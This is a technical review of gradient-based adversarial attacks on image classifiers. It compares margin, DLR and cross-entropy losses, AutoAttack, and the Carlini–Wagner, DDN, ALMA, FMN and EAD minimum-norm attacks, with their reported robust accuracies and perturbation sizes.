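Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. They used Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

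They then put together AutoAttack, which counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail:

- APGD with untargeted cross-entropy;
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
- the targeted version of FAB, a minimum-norm attack, with the same number of targets;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries.

The targeted form of DLR has Z_y − Z_t in the numerator, where t is the target class, and subtracts the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator. With the original denominator, the loss would stay at −1 whenever the true class had the largest logit and the target had the third-largest.

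On one CIFAR-10 defence, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while targeted DLR reduced it to zero. Across the deterministic defences, targeted DLR was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network. But cross-entropy did better than DLR on most of the defences that add randomness to the classifier, which is one reason AutoAttack keeps it.

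### Where the margin loss misleads an attack

The untargeted margin depends on only one wrong class at a time, the runner-up. Suppose an attacker can move an image along a line by up to 2 units in either direction. The true class leads "dog" by 1.0 and "frog" by 1.5. Moving left reduces the lead over "dog" by 0.4 per unit and increases the lead over "frog", while moving right reduces the lead over "frog" by 1 per unit and increases the lead over "dog". Because "dog" is the runner-up, gradient descent on the margin moves left and stops at the 2-unit limit with a margin of 0.2. Moving 1.5 units to the right would have reached "frog". If a step changes the runner-up, the gradient changes abruptly and the attack may head in a new direction.

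*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore minimises Z_y − Z_t separately for each wrong class t and keeps the best result. Compared with the untargeted margin, this raised the success rate of 20-step PGD from 49.13% to 51.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.19% to 82.97% on Tiny-ImageNet. Some of the gain may come from making more attempts, one for each wrong class. The full minimum-margin attack adds APGD's adaptive step sizes, tries only the few wrong classes with the highest initial probabilities, and stops at the first success. On CIFAR-10, trying three classes gave 99.13% of the performance of trying all nine in about a third of the time.

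The choice of competing class may matter less when comparing models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 42 image encoders by how their margins changed under attack, once measuring the margin against the original runner-up throughout and once against whichever wrong class was strongest at the time. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. But we can infer little from this about individual images, and an image's upper bound depends on finding the class that is easiest to reach.

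The two logit gradients can also push the attack in opposite directions. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an attacker can move an input up to 2 units either way along a line. At the starting point, the true class's logit falls steeply to the right, while the wrong class's logit rises gently to the left. The steep slope dominates the margin's gradient, so the attack moves to +2, where the label is still correct. If the attack had followed only the wrong class's logit, it would have reached −2, where the classifier fails.

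They found the same pattern in trained networks. On four CIFAR-10 defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, PGD succeeded more often when it raised only the largest wrong logit than when it used the full margin. On a network with standard adversarial training, the full margin worked better. For one of the imbalanced defences, they plotted the margin loss around an image. The loss was flat in the direction that lowers the true class's logit but rose sharply in the opposite direction. The attack could succeed by moving in that opposite direction, even though this raised the true class's logit, because the margin still shrank.

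Each run of their margin decomposition attack starts by following only one of the two logits and finishes with the full margin. The starting logit switches from one restart to the next. The table lists robust accuracy, in per cent, under this attack and other untargeted attacks for five of their 17 CIFAR-10 defences, at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and with 100 steps per run.

| Defence | PGD, margin | PGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Margin decomposition |
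|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust WideResNet | 64.28 | 64.98 | 64.38 | 62.91 |
| Standard adversarial training | 51.49 | 45.32 | 51.22 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.12 | 73.05 | 52.87 | 45.07 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.68 | 60.61 | 50.54 | 39.91 |
| JARN-AT1 | 50.15 | 19.36 | 20.57 | 17.32 |

For 12 of the 17 defences, PGD with the margin loss gave a robust accuracy within 7 points of the decomposition attack's. For the other five, it overestimated robust accuracy by 20 to 33 points. On JARN-AT1, which trains the network's input gradients to resemble natural images, cross-entropy worked far better than the margin loss.

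Part of this difference comes from the search procedure rather than the loss. The decomposition attack starts with steps of 2ε and gradually reduces them, while the PGD runs used a small fixed step. On adversarial interpolation, small-step PGD on the margin to each wrong class in turn left 66.30% accuracy. The targeted decomposition attack ended with the same margins but left 37.54%, almost exactly the same as targeted DLR with APGD's adaptive steps (37.53%). Trying every wrong class was therefore not enough with small-step PGD, and a better search lowered accuracy much further with or without DLR's denominator.

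Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as one cause of imbalance. This training technique moves part of the correct label's weight to the wrong classes, which tends to even out their logits and weaken their gradients. When they added it to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition fell from 44.70% to 44.54%. The model only appeared more robust because label smoothing had made the PGD attack less effective.

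### Which loss is strongest

Xie and colleagues compared losses on 29 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. They proposed that attackers maximise the probability margin, which is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. With both PGD and APGD, this loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin on every network, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The advantage was largest on ImageNet, averaging 1.22 points. On one large ImageNet network, robust accuracy under PGD was 58.42% with cross-entropy, 59.17% with DLR, 58.63% with the logit margin and 57.24% with the probability margin.

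Apart from its cut-off at zero, this is the untargeted counterpart of f2, which failed in more than half of Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The different results are compatible because a fixed-budget attack doesn't have to balance the loss against a distance, and PGD with sign steps ignores the size of the gradient unless the gradient rounds to zero. The networks also differ, since adversarially trained networks probably have less extreme probabilities than an ordinary MNIST classifier. Scaling up their logits far enough would make the probability margin flat again.

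Xie and colleagues also ran PGD with a loss called MIFPE, which was usually stronger than the probability margin. It gave lower robust accuracy on 28 of the 29 networks, usually by about half a point, but more than 3 points higher on the remaining one. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) explains that MIFPE rescales the logits to make floating-point errors less harmful. Much of cross-entropy's poor reputation may therefore come from the scale of the logits it receives.

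The ranking of the losses changes again when an attack tries each wrong class separately. Gao and colleagues tested seven ways of scaling the difference between the true class and a target class on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Plain logits produced 5,219 successes, softmax probabilities 5,172 and targeted DLR 5,078. Plain logits failed on only two of the images where DLR succeeded. This test used fixed step sizes, so it doesn't contradict DLR's good results with APGD.

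These differences between well-behaved losses are small compared with the failures of 20 points or more that can occur on particular defences. The differences also come from L-infinity attacks. When Croce and Hein repeated their comparison on networks trained for L2 robustness, cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR gave nearly the same results.

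## Searching for the smallest L2 perturbation

The L2 attack combines the weighted penalty and the logit-gap loss f with a search over images. Carlini and Wagner don't let the optimiser change the pixels directly. They give each pixel intensity a free variable w_i and define the altered image x′ by

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big).$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so x′ is a valid image whatever the values of w. The attack can therefore minimise

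$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

over w without any further constraint.

### The complete attack

The search takes the network, an image x, a target label t, the confidence κ (normally 0), the number of weights c to try and the number of optimiser steps per weight. It either returns a valid image that the network labels t and that image's L2 distance from x, or reports that the attack failed.

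1. Set c to a small value, such as 0.01.
2. Choose w so that x′ equals the original image x.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to w and take one step with Adam. If x′ now has the label t and is closer to x than any earlier success, store it. Repeat this for the chosen number of steps.
4. If the descent produced a success, make c the upper end of the search range. If it didn't, make c the lower end. The next weight is the midpoint of the range, or ten times c if no weight has worked yet.
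5. Go back to step 2 until the attack has tried the chosen number of weights.
6. If time allows, repeat the descent from random points in the L2 ball around x whose radius is the best distance so far.
7. Round every intensity of the stored image to one of the 256 levels that an image file can hold. If the image loses the label t, adjust one intensity at a time until the label returns.

Carlini and Wagner call the search for c a "modified binary search" but don't give its details. One simple way to find the upper end of the range is to multiply c by ten until a descent succeeds. In the earlier linear example, where the margin at distance d is 3 − 2d, a descent succeeds only if c is at least 1.5. Starting at 0.01, the search fails with 0.01, 0.1 and 1, then succeeds with 10. It then tries midpoints, succeeding with 5.5, 3.25, 2.125 and 1.5625 and failing with 1.28. After these nine descents,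 the smallest successful c is about 4% above the threshold.

Step 3 stores the best image because a descent can cross the boundary many times, and its last image may be on the wrong side. The random starts in step 6 make the attack less likely to end in a poor local minimum. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every random start is about as far from x as the best known example, but in a different direction.

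### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh substitution with two kinds of clipping. Projected gradient descent, one of the two, changes the pixels directly and clips them after each step. This can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. If momentum is increasing a pixel's value when it reaches 1, clipping holds the value there but leaves the momentum unchanged. When the gradient reverses, several steps may pass before the value starts to decrease.

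The other method, clipped gradient descent, lets the variable leave the permitted range and clips only the copy that enters the network. Suppose a pixel's variable has risen to 1.3. The network receives 1, and would still receive 1 if the variable dropped to 1.25, so the derivative of f with respect to this variable is zero. The descent can get stuck here even if an intensity of 0.9 would be better. (As the paper prints the formula, only f uses the clipped value. The distance term would then still pull the variable back, so the pixel would get stuck completely only if the distance used the clipped value too.)

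On MNIST with the logit-gap loss and random targets, clipped descent gave an average L2 distance of 4.11, compared with 3.47 for the tanh substitution and 3.41 for projected descent. All three methods found an adversarial example every time. The tanh substitution avoids the flat regions and works with any optimiser, but this test doesn't show that it finds closer examples than projected descent.

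The change of variables also makes nearly black and nearly white pixels respond slowly to changes in w. The slope of x′_i with respect to w_i is 2x′_i(1 − x′_i), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for an intensity of 0.01. Adam partly compensates by dividing each coordinate's step by the recent size of that coordinate's gradient. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite w, and Carlini and Wagner avoid the resulting division by zero by scaling by slightly more than ½.

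They report that plain gradient descent, descent with momentum and Adam all found equally good solutions, but that Adam was much faster.

### Rounding to 256 levels

The optimiser treats intensities as continuous, so the attack has to round its final image to whole intensity levels. Rounding makes little difference to an attack that changes every pixel by 10%, but it can undo a much smaller perturbation. An input to Inception v3, the ImageNet network in the original experiments, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 intensities. If an L2 perturbation of 0.32 were spread evenly over them, each would change by about 0.0006, or 0.16 of a level, and rounding would restore the original image. Real perturbations are uneven, so some of the larger changes survive.

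Carlini and Wagner report that the greedy repair in step 7 never failed, and they measure success rates on the rounded images. An attack that skips this step may return a point that no image file can represent. The distance to that point is still an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation for a classifier that accepts continuous inputs, but not necessarily for one that accepts only stored images.

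### The cost of the search

The paper's comparison of losses used 20 weights and 10,000 steps per weight. That is 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target, or 1.8 million if the attacker tries all nine wrong digits on an MNIST image. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam got to within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, but they ran 10,000 "for completeness". They write that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, although their L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones.

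Later comparisons often use nine weights. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues attribute this number to Carlini and Wagner, along with a starting value of 0.01, up to 10,000 steps per weight, and a rule that ends unproductive descents early. With these settings, the attack took an average of 54,007 gradient computations per image on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 images on one graphics card took about 14 minutes for MNIST, 30 minutes for CIFAR-10 and more than 35 hours for ImageNet.

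They also tried two settings that needed much less computation, with at most 100 steps in total, after tuning the learning rate and the starting weight for each dataset. The table lists the average L2 distance of successful untargeted attacks, followed by the success rate when the attack had to reach the hardest target class. For ImageNet, they took the hardest target from 100 random classes and copied the success rate of the full setting from the original paper.

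| Weights × steps | MNIST distance | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10, hardest target | ImageNet distance | ImageNet, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 25 | 1.74 | 69.9% | 0.192 | 98.7% | 1.58 | 80.6% |
| 1 × 100 | 1.59 | 31.7% | 0.173 | 95.8% | 0.99 | 66.2% |
| 9 × 10,000 | 1.40 | 100% | 0.154 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |

The reduced settings did worst on ImageNet, where they gave distances two to three times as long. The size of Adam's steps probably explains much of this. Adam's first step changes every w_i by about the learning rate, and the lowest rate that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues tried for these settings was 0.01. That changes a mid-grey pixel by about 0.005. Over 268,203 intensities, this adds up to an L2 distance of about 2.6, more than five times the distance the full attack finds. A run of 25 or 100 steps leaves few steps to bring the image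 back towards the original.

A more moderate reduction in steps can leave the perturbation size almost unchanged. Rony, Granger and colleagues compared 1,000 steps per weight with 10,000 on three CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks. The typical distance was the same to two decimal places, 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on ImageNet, although the longer runs used about ten times as many gradient computations. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's remark about 1,000 steps. Even the shorter runs used 7,000 to 8,000 gradient computations per image, mainly because the attack repeated the descent for each weight.

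### The original results against DeepFool

Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear around the current image. DeepFool calculates the smallest change to the image that would change the predicted label under this approximation, applies it, and repeats until the network's actual prediction changes. It then stops without searching for a smaller perturbation.

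The table gives average distances on networks without special defences, where every attack succeeded on every image. The easiest and hardest targets are the classes with the smallest and largest distances for each image, out of all wrong classes or, on ImageNet, 100 random ones.

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner, easiest target | Carlini–Wagner, random target | Carlini–Wagner, hardest target |
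|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

DeepFool's L2 distances were 1.6 times as large as the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST, 5 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 times on ImageNet. But the Carlini–Wagner attack used more computation. Its figures for the easiest target are the best of many long targeted attacks, while DeepFool ran once and took far fewer steps.

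The random-target average of 1.76 on MNIST is about half of the 3.47 that the same paper reports for the logit gap in its comparison of losses. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A different pixel scale can't fully explain it, because that would change every distance by the same factor, and the ratio between the two sets of results is 1.4 for the easiest target and 2.3 for the hardest.

The Carlini–Wagner attack's advantage on CIFAR-10 was much smaller when Rony, Hafemann and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different implementation of DeepFool and newly trained networks. DeepFool's average L2 distance was 0.180, against 0.154 for the full Carlini–Wagner attack. On ImageNet, DeepFool's distance was shorter, at 0.380 against 0.469, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack in its direct untargeted form instead of trying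 many targets, which may explain why 0.469 is longer than the original 0.32.

DeepFool was much less reliable elsewhere. It failed on about a quarter of the images for the ordinary MNIST network. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, its average distance was 4.96, compared with 2.08 for Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool's short sequence of linear approximations can therefore work very well on some networks but give a very loose upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation on others.

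### DDN replaces the weight with a radius

Because the best c varies so much between images, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues removed it. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps the image at a chosen distance from the original and uses gradients only to decide the direction. It starts at the original image with a radius ε of 1, and each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current image, rescale it to length α, and add it to the perturbation.
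2. If the current image is already misclassified, multiply ε by 0.95. If it isn't, multiply ε by 1.05.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 length is exactly ε.
4. Clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and round them to 256 levels.

The attack returns the closest misclassified image it has seen. The step length α falls gradually from 1 to 0.01, so early iterations can change direction a lot and later ones make small corrections. Cross-entropy causes fewer problems here than in a weighted sum, because the attack doesn't weigh it against the distance and uses only the direction of its gradient. If the gradient rounds to zero, the attack still has no direction to follow.

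In the linear example, the first gradient already points towards the nearest boundary point, at distance 1.5. The radius grows from 1 by 5% per iteration and reaches 1.55 after nine iterations, where the attack succeeds. The radius then drops to 1.47, where the attack fails, and rises to 1.547, where it succeeds again. Each pair of iterations multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful distances shrink by 0.25% at a time. After about 35 iterations, the best distance is 1.502. The Carlini–Wagner search needed nine complete descents for the same problem.

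The factor of 5% comes from the rounding. The smallest change to a stored image alters one intensity by one level, an L2 distance of 1/255. To reach it from a radius of 1, the attack must shrink the radius below 1.5/255, or about 0.0059, because larger values would round up to two levels. Multiplying 1 by 0.95 a hundred times gives approximately this number.

With 100 gradient computations per image, DDN gave an average distance of 1.46 on the ordinary MNIST network, 4% longer than the full Carlini–Wagner attack. Its average distance was shorter on CIFAR-10 (0.150 against 0.154) and ImageNet (0.383 against 0.469). It found no adversarial example for 0.4% of the ImageNet images in 100 steps, but succeeded on all of them in 300. The 100-step attack took less than 10 minutes on 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with 35 hours for Carlini–Wagner.

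### ALMA adjusts the weight during the descent

The Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks (ALMA), which Rony, Granger and colleagues proposed in 2020, still adds a penalty to the distance but updates its weight after every step. It writes the condition for misclassification as h < 0, where h is the rescaled margin DLR with its sign reversed. ALMA minimises

$$D(x', x) + P(h, \rho, \mu),$$

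where D is the distance and P is a smooth penalty. The multiplier μ replaces c, and the parameter ρ controls how sharply the penalty bends. The slope of P is

$$P'(h) = \begin{cases} \mu + 2\mu\rho h + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 h^2 & \text{if } h \ge 0,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu}{(1-\rho h)^2} & \text{if } h < 0. \end{cases}$$

At every iteration, ALMA moves μ part of the way towards this slope:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\mu + (1-\alpha)\,P'(h).$$

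Suppose μ and ρ are both 1 and α is 0.9. If the image is still correctly classified with h = 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and μ rises to about 1.11. If the image is misclassified with h = −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to about 0.94. So μ rises when the attack fails, falls when it succeeds, and stays the same only when h is zero, where the image is on the decision boundary.

P is smooth, but its slope at the boundary is μ rather than zero, so unlike the squared hinge, it can place the minimum exactly on the boundary at a finite weight. In the linear example, if h is the margin 3 − 2d and D is the squared distance, the slopes of D and the penalty cancel at the boundary when μ is 1.5. This is the Lagrange multiplier that the Carlini–Wagner attack approaches from above through repeated descents.

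Textbook augmented Lagrangian methods also adjust a multiplier, but only after approximately solving the minimisation for its current value. Rony, Granger and colleagues found this too slow for attacks, so they combined the two loops and updated the multiplier μ at every step. Without averaging, μ jumped to very high values, which pushed the image too far from the original. On one MNIST image, averaging with α = 0.9 reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

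If ALMA has found no adversarial example for an image and h has not fallen by at least 5% in the last ten steps, it multiplies ρ by 1.2. The step size stays constant until it finds one, then falls to a hundredth of its starting value. ALMA clips the pixels after each step even though its optimiser uses momentum, so an attack of this kind does not need the tanh substitution.

### FMN estimates the radius from the margin

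DDN always rescales the perturbation to the full radius, which suits the L2 norm but works poorly for sparse perturbations. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) proposed FMN in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. FMN treats the radius ε as an upper limit and shortens a perturbation only if it is longer than ε. It also uses the margin instead of cross-entropy and doesn't need a starting value for the radius.

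Until it finds its first adversarial example, FMN estimates the distance to the decision boundary by assuming that the margin keeps falling at its current rate. In the L2 version, the radius is

$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_2 + \frac{M(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla M(x+\delta)\|_2}.$$

In the linear example, this gives 0 + 3/2 = 1.5 at the original image, which is the minimum distortion. On a real network the margin is curved, so the first estimate may be too small or too large. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, describes a version that instead starts with an infinite radius, so no limit applies to the first moves.

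After the first success, FMN shrinks the radius by a factor of 1 − γ whenever the current image is misclassified, and never lets it exceed the best distance so far. When the image is correctly classified, the radius grows by a factor of 1 + γ. The fraction γ starts at 5% or 30% and falls to 0.01%, which gradually reduces oscillation across the boundary. DDN keeps its 5% throughout. Between changes of radius, FMN takes a gradient step to lower the margin, projects the perturbation into the ball, and clips the pixels. The step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size, and it also decreases during the run.

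FMN can also start from an image of another class. It then searches along the line between the two images for a point near the boundary and uses its remaining steps to reduce the distance to the original image.

Pintor and colleagues compared the L2 attacks after 1,000 evaluations of the network. On an ordinary MNIST network, the median distance was 1.41 for FMN, 1.46 for DDN and 1.49 for Carlini–Wagner. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the medians were 0.61, 0.64 and 0.67, in the same order. These figures understate the computation all the attacks used, since each image's distance is the best of several runs with different settings. When the settings were the same for every image, DDN found smaller perturbations than FMN on the ordinary MNIST network, with a median distance of 1.47 against 1.61.

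The limit of 1,000 evaluations was also severe for Carlini–Wagner, because it had to cover the attack's search over c. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, its median distance was 4.22, compared with 1.23 for FMN. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues had earlier got a median of 2.11 with the full Carlini–Wagner attack on what is probably the same network. More steps therefore halved the distance, but the resulting upper bound was still much looser than FMN's.

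FMN needed between 7 and 190 evaluations, depending on the network, to come within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000. Carlini–Wagner needed between 33 and 799 on the networks where it succeeded on at least half of the images. Both attacks took a similar amount of time per evaluation, so FMN was faster because it needed fewer evaluations.

### Distances for a given number of steps

Rony, Granger and colleagues tested Carlini–Wagner and its three successors on four MNIST, three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet networks. Some of the networks had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training or similar defences. For each dataset, the table shows the geometric mean of its networks' median L2 distances. Success rates below 99% are in brackets.

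| Attack | Gradient computations per image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 1,000 | 7,200–8,600 | undefined (40%) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 | 67,000–86,000 | undefined (40%) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| DDN | 100 | 1.86 (98%) | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN | 100 | 3.18 (71%) | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 1.77 (96%) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
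| ALMA | 100 | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner was within about 5% of the best result in the table, and its main disadvantage was the amount of computation it needed. On ImageNet, its perturbations were about 60% larger than ALMA's, and running ten times as many steps did not shrink them. More computation alone would probably not have closed this gap, though a different learning rate might have.

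The MNIST success rate of 40% is low mainly because of one network, trained with CROWN-IBP, which makes robustness easier to prove. Carlini–Wagner succeeded on only 3% of images for that network, so it gave no upper bound for nearly all of them. ALMA with 1,000 steps found an adversarial example for every image. The 100-step versions of FMN and ALMA also did poorly on MNIST, giving much longer distances than DDN with the same number of steps. Pintor and colleagues suspect that some robust MNIST networks have flat regions and noisy gradients around the original images, which would slow the first part of the search.

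### A minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues introduced APGD_min, which turns the fixed-budget attack APGD into a minimum-norm attack by changing the radius within a single run. An attacker can also find a small perturbation with APGD itself, but must rerun the whole attack at each radius, much as Carlini–Wagner repeats its descent for each c.

Most of the attack's rules for the radius come from FMN. The initial radius comes from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. The radius shrinks towards the best distance so far after a success and grows after a failure, and these changes get smaller during the run. The attack takes its adaptive step size from APGD and also scales it with the radius. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the closest adversarial example. It can use either cross-entropy or DLR as its loss.

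Scionis and colleagues limited each run to 500 steps, or 1,000 forward and backward passes. They then built combinations of attacks by repeatedly adding the run that most improved the results per additional pass. Their smallest L2 combination used 4,000 passes: 1,600 for APGD_min, 1,000 for ALMA and 1,400 for Primal-Dual Gradient Descent. DDN and FMN were available but received none because they added too little to the other attacks to justify the extra passes, which doesn't show that they were weak on their own. The seven minimum-norm methods available for the combinations did not include the Carlini–Wagner attack.

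## The choice of norm: L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity

An L2 attack favours perturbations with a short Euclidean length, while other norms favour different ones. Carlini and Wagner built separate attacks for L0 and L-infinity because earlier papers had measured distortion in those norms. They write that no distance metric perfectly measures what people see as similar, and leave the search for a better one to future work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a norm as an explicit statement of what the attacker may do, not as a model of human vision.

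### What a small budget permits

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 intensities, and one intensity level is 1/255. Budgets of the usual size permit very different changes:

- An L0 budget of 13 pixels lets the attacker give 13 pixels any colour and leaves the other 1,011 alone.
- An L1 budget of 12 is enough to switch 12 intensities from black to full brightness, or to change all 3,072 by about one level.
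- An L2 budget of 0.5 is enough to change one intensity by half its range, or all of them by 2.3 levels.
- An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every intensity change by up to eight levels.

A linear classifier shows which of the permitted changes an attacker would choose. Suppose an image has four intensities and its margin is M(x + δ) = 1.8 + w·δ, with w = (4, 2, 2, 1). Ignoring the pixel limits, the smallest successful perturbations are:

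- in L-infinity, −0.2 on every intensity;
- in L2, −(0.288, 0.144, 0.144, 0.072), which has length 0.36;
- in L1, −0.45 on the first intensity alone.

The L-infinity attacker uses only the signs of w, the L2 attacker moves in proportion to w, and the L1 attacker changes only the intensity with the largest weight. The minimum distance in a norm is the margin divided by the dual norm of w. L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself, so the minimum distances here are 1.8/9 in L-infinity, 1.8/5 in L2 and 1.8/4 in L1. The L1 solution changes one intensity, which is also the smallest possible L0 size, but this works only if that intensity starts at 0.45 or more. If it starts at 0.3, turning it black lowers the margin by only 1.2, and the attacker has to change a second one.

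### The L0 attack

L0 counts changed pixels, so its value jumps in whole steps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead starts with every pixel available and removes pixels one at a time:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the available pixels.
2. At the adversarial example it finds, compute the gradient g of the loss f. Multiply each pixel's gradient by that pixel's change, which estimates how much the change has lowered f.
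3. Restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last success.

(The paper prints the rule in step 3 as choosing the smallest g_i δ_i. Useful changes make this product negative, so the printed rule would freeze the most useful pixel, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that the least useful one is meant.) A pixel can change a lot without affecting the classifier much, and a simpler rule, freezing the pixel that has changed least, gave L0 distortions 1.5 times as high.

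Each call to the L2 attack needs a weight c, which starts at a low value such as 10⁻⁴ and doubles until a run succeeds or c exceeds a limit such as 10¹⁰. Each run starts from the previous solution, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the best perturbation only slightly. The final set of pixels is small but not necessarily the smallest, since the attack never unfreezes a pixel.

The earlier standard for L0, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and repeatedly adding the pair that appears most useful for reaching the target label. With random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average, while JSMA changed 56 when it used logits (JSMA-Z) and 45 when it used softmax probabilities (JSMA-F). On CIFAR-10 the averages were 13, 58 and 110, in the same order. JSMA could not run on ImageNet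 because each step would have to consider about 2³⁶ pairs. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached random targets there by changing 410 pixels on average, which is under 0.5% of the image, compared with 2% for the 16 pixels on MNIST.

The L0 changes to MNIST digits are easy to see, but almost none of the L2 changes are. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels without limiting how much each one changes, so a change to only 16 pixels can still be conspicuous.

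### The L-infinity attack

The L-infinity distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. If the largest change is 0.50 and the second-largest is 0.49, the distance term reduces the first but has no effect on the second, so the loss term can increase the second without penalty. After the next step the two may be 0.49 and 0.50, and gradient descent can keep swapping them without lowering the maximum. With thousands of pixels near the maximum, gradient descent makes almost no progress.

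Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on everything above a threshold τ:

$$\min_{\delta} \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\; 0).$$

The paper omits the absolute value around δ_i, but a decrease of 0.5 must count as much as an increase of 0.5. With τ = 0.45, the penalty in the example is 0.05 + 0.04, and it pushes both changes down equally. The threshold τ starts at 1, where the penalty is zero for any valid image and the attack only has to find some adversarial example. If every change ends up below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. Otherwise it stops. It takes about 17 reductions to reach a distortion of 0.16 and about 41 to reach 0.013. The attack chooses c by doubling it, as in the L0 version.

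Carlini and Wagner compared their L-infinity attack with iterative gradient sign, which is essentially PGD under L-infinity without the random start, and searched for the smallest ε at which it worked. For random targets, their attack's average distortion was 0.16 on MNIST, 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet, compared with 0.19, 0.014 and 0.01 for iterative gradient sign. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign did better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner state that their attacks found closer examples for every metric and dataset. Iterative gradient sign was also about ten times faster. The threshold method therefore solves the oscillation problem, but using only the signs of the gradient avoids it with less computation.

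Carlini and Wagner also report that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value. This cannot hold for every image and target, because flipping that bit changes a value by only 0.0039, while their average L-infinity distortion was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely target.

### L1 and elastic-net attacks

L1 lies between L0 and L2. Like L0, it favours sparse perturbations, but it changes continuously and an optimiser can handle it. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added an L1 term to the Carlini–Wagner L2 objective:

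$$\min_{x'} \; c \cdot f(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

With β = 0, this is the original attack. Statisticians call the combination of L1 and squared L2 penalties an elastic net, hence the name "elastic-net attacks to deep neural networks" (EAD).

The L1 term has a corner at zero, which is often the best value for a pixel's change. Ordinary gradient descent would keep stepping across zero and leave many tiny changes, so EAD uses soft thresholding instead. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the smooth terms, then moves every pixel's total change towards zero by β, or sets it to exactly zero if its magnitude is less than β. With β = 0.1, changes of 0.25, 0.12 and −0.04 become 0.15, 0.02 and 0. The attack then clips the pixels to the valid range.

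The standard form of this algorithm shrinks by β times the step size, but Chen and colleagues shrink by β itself. With their β of 0.001 and initial step size of 0.01, this gives the L1 term 100 times its weight in the stated objective, so their β values are better read as the amount of shrinkage than as the L1 weight.

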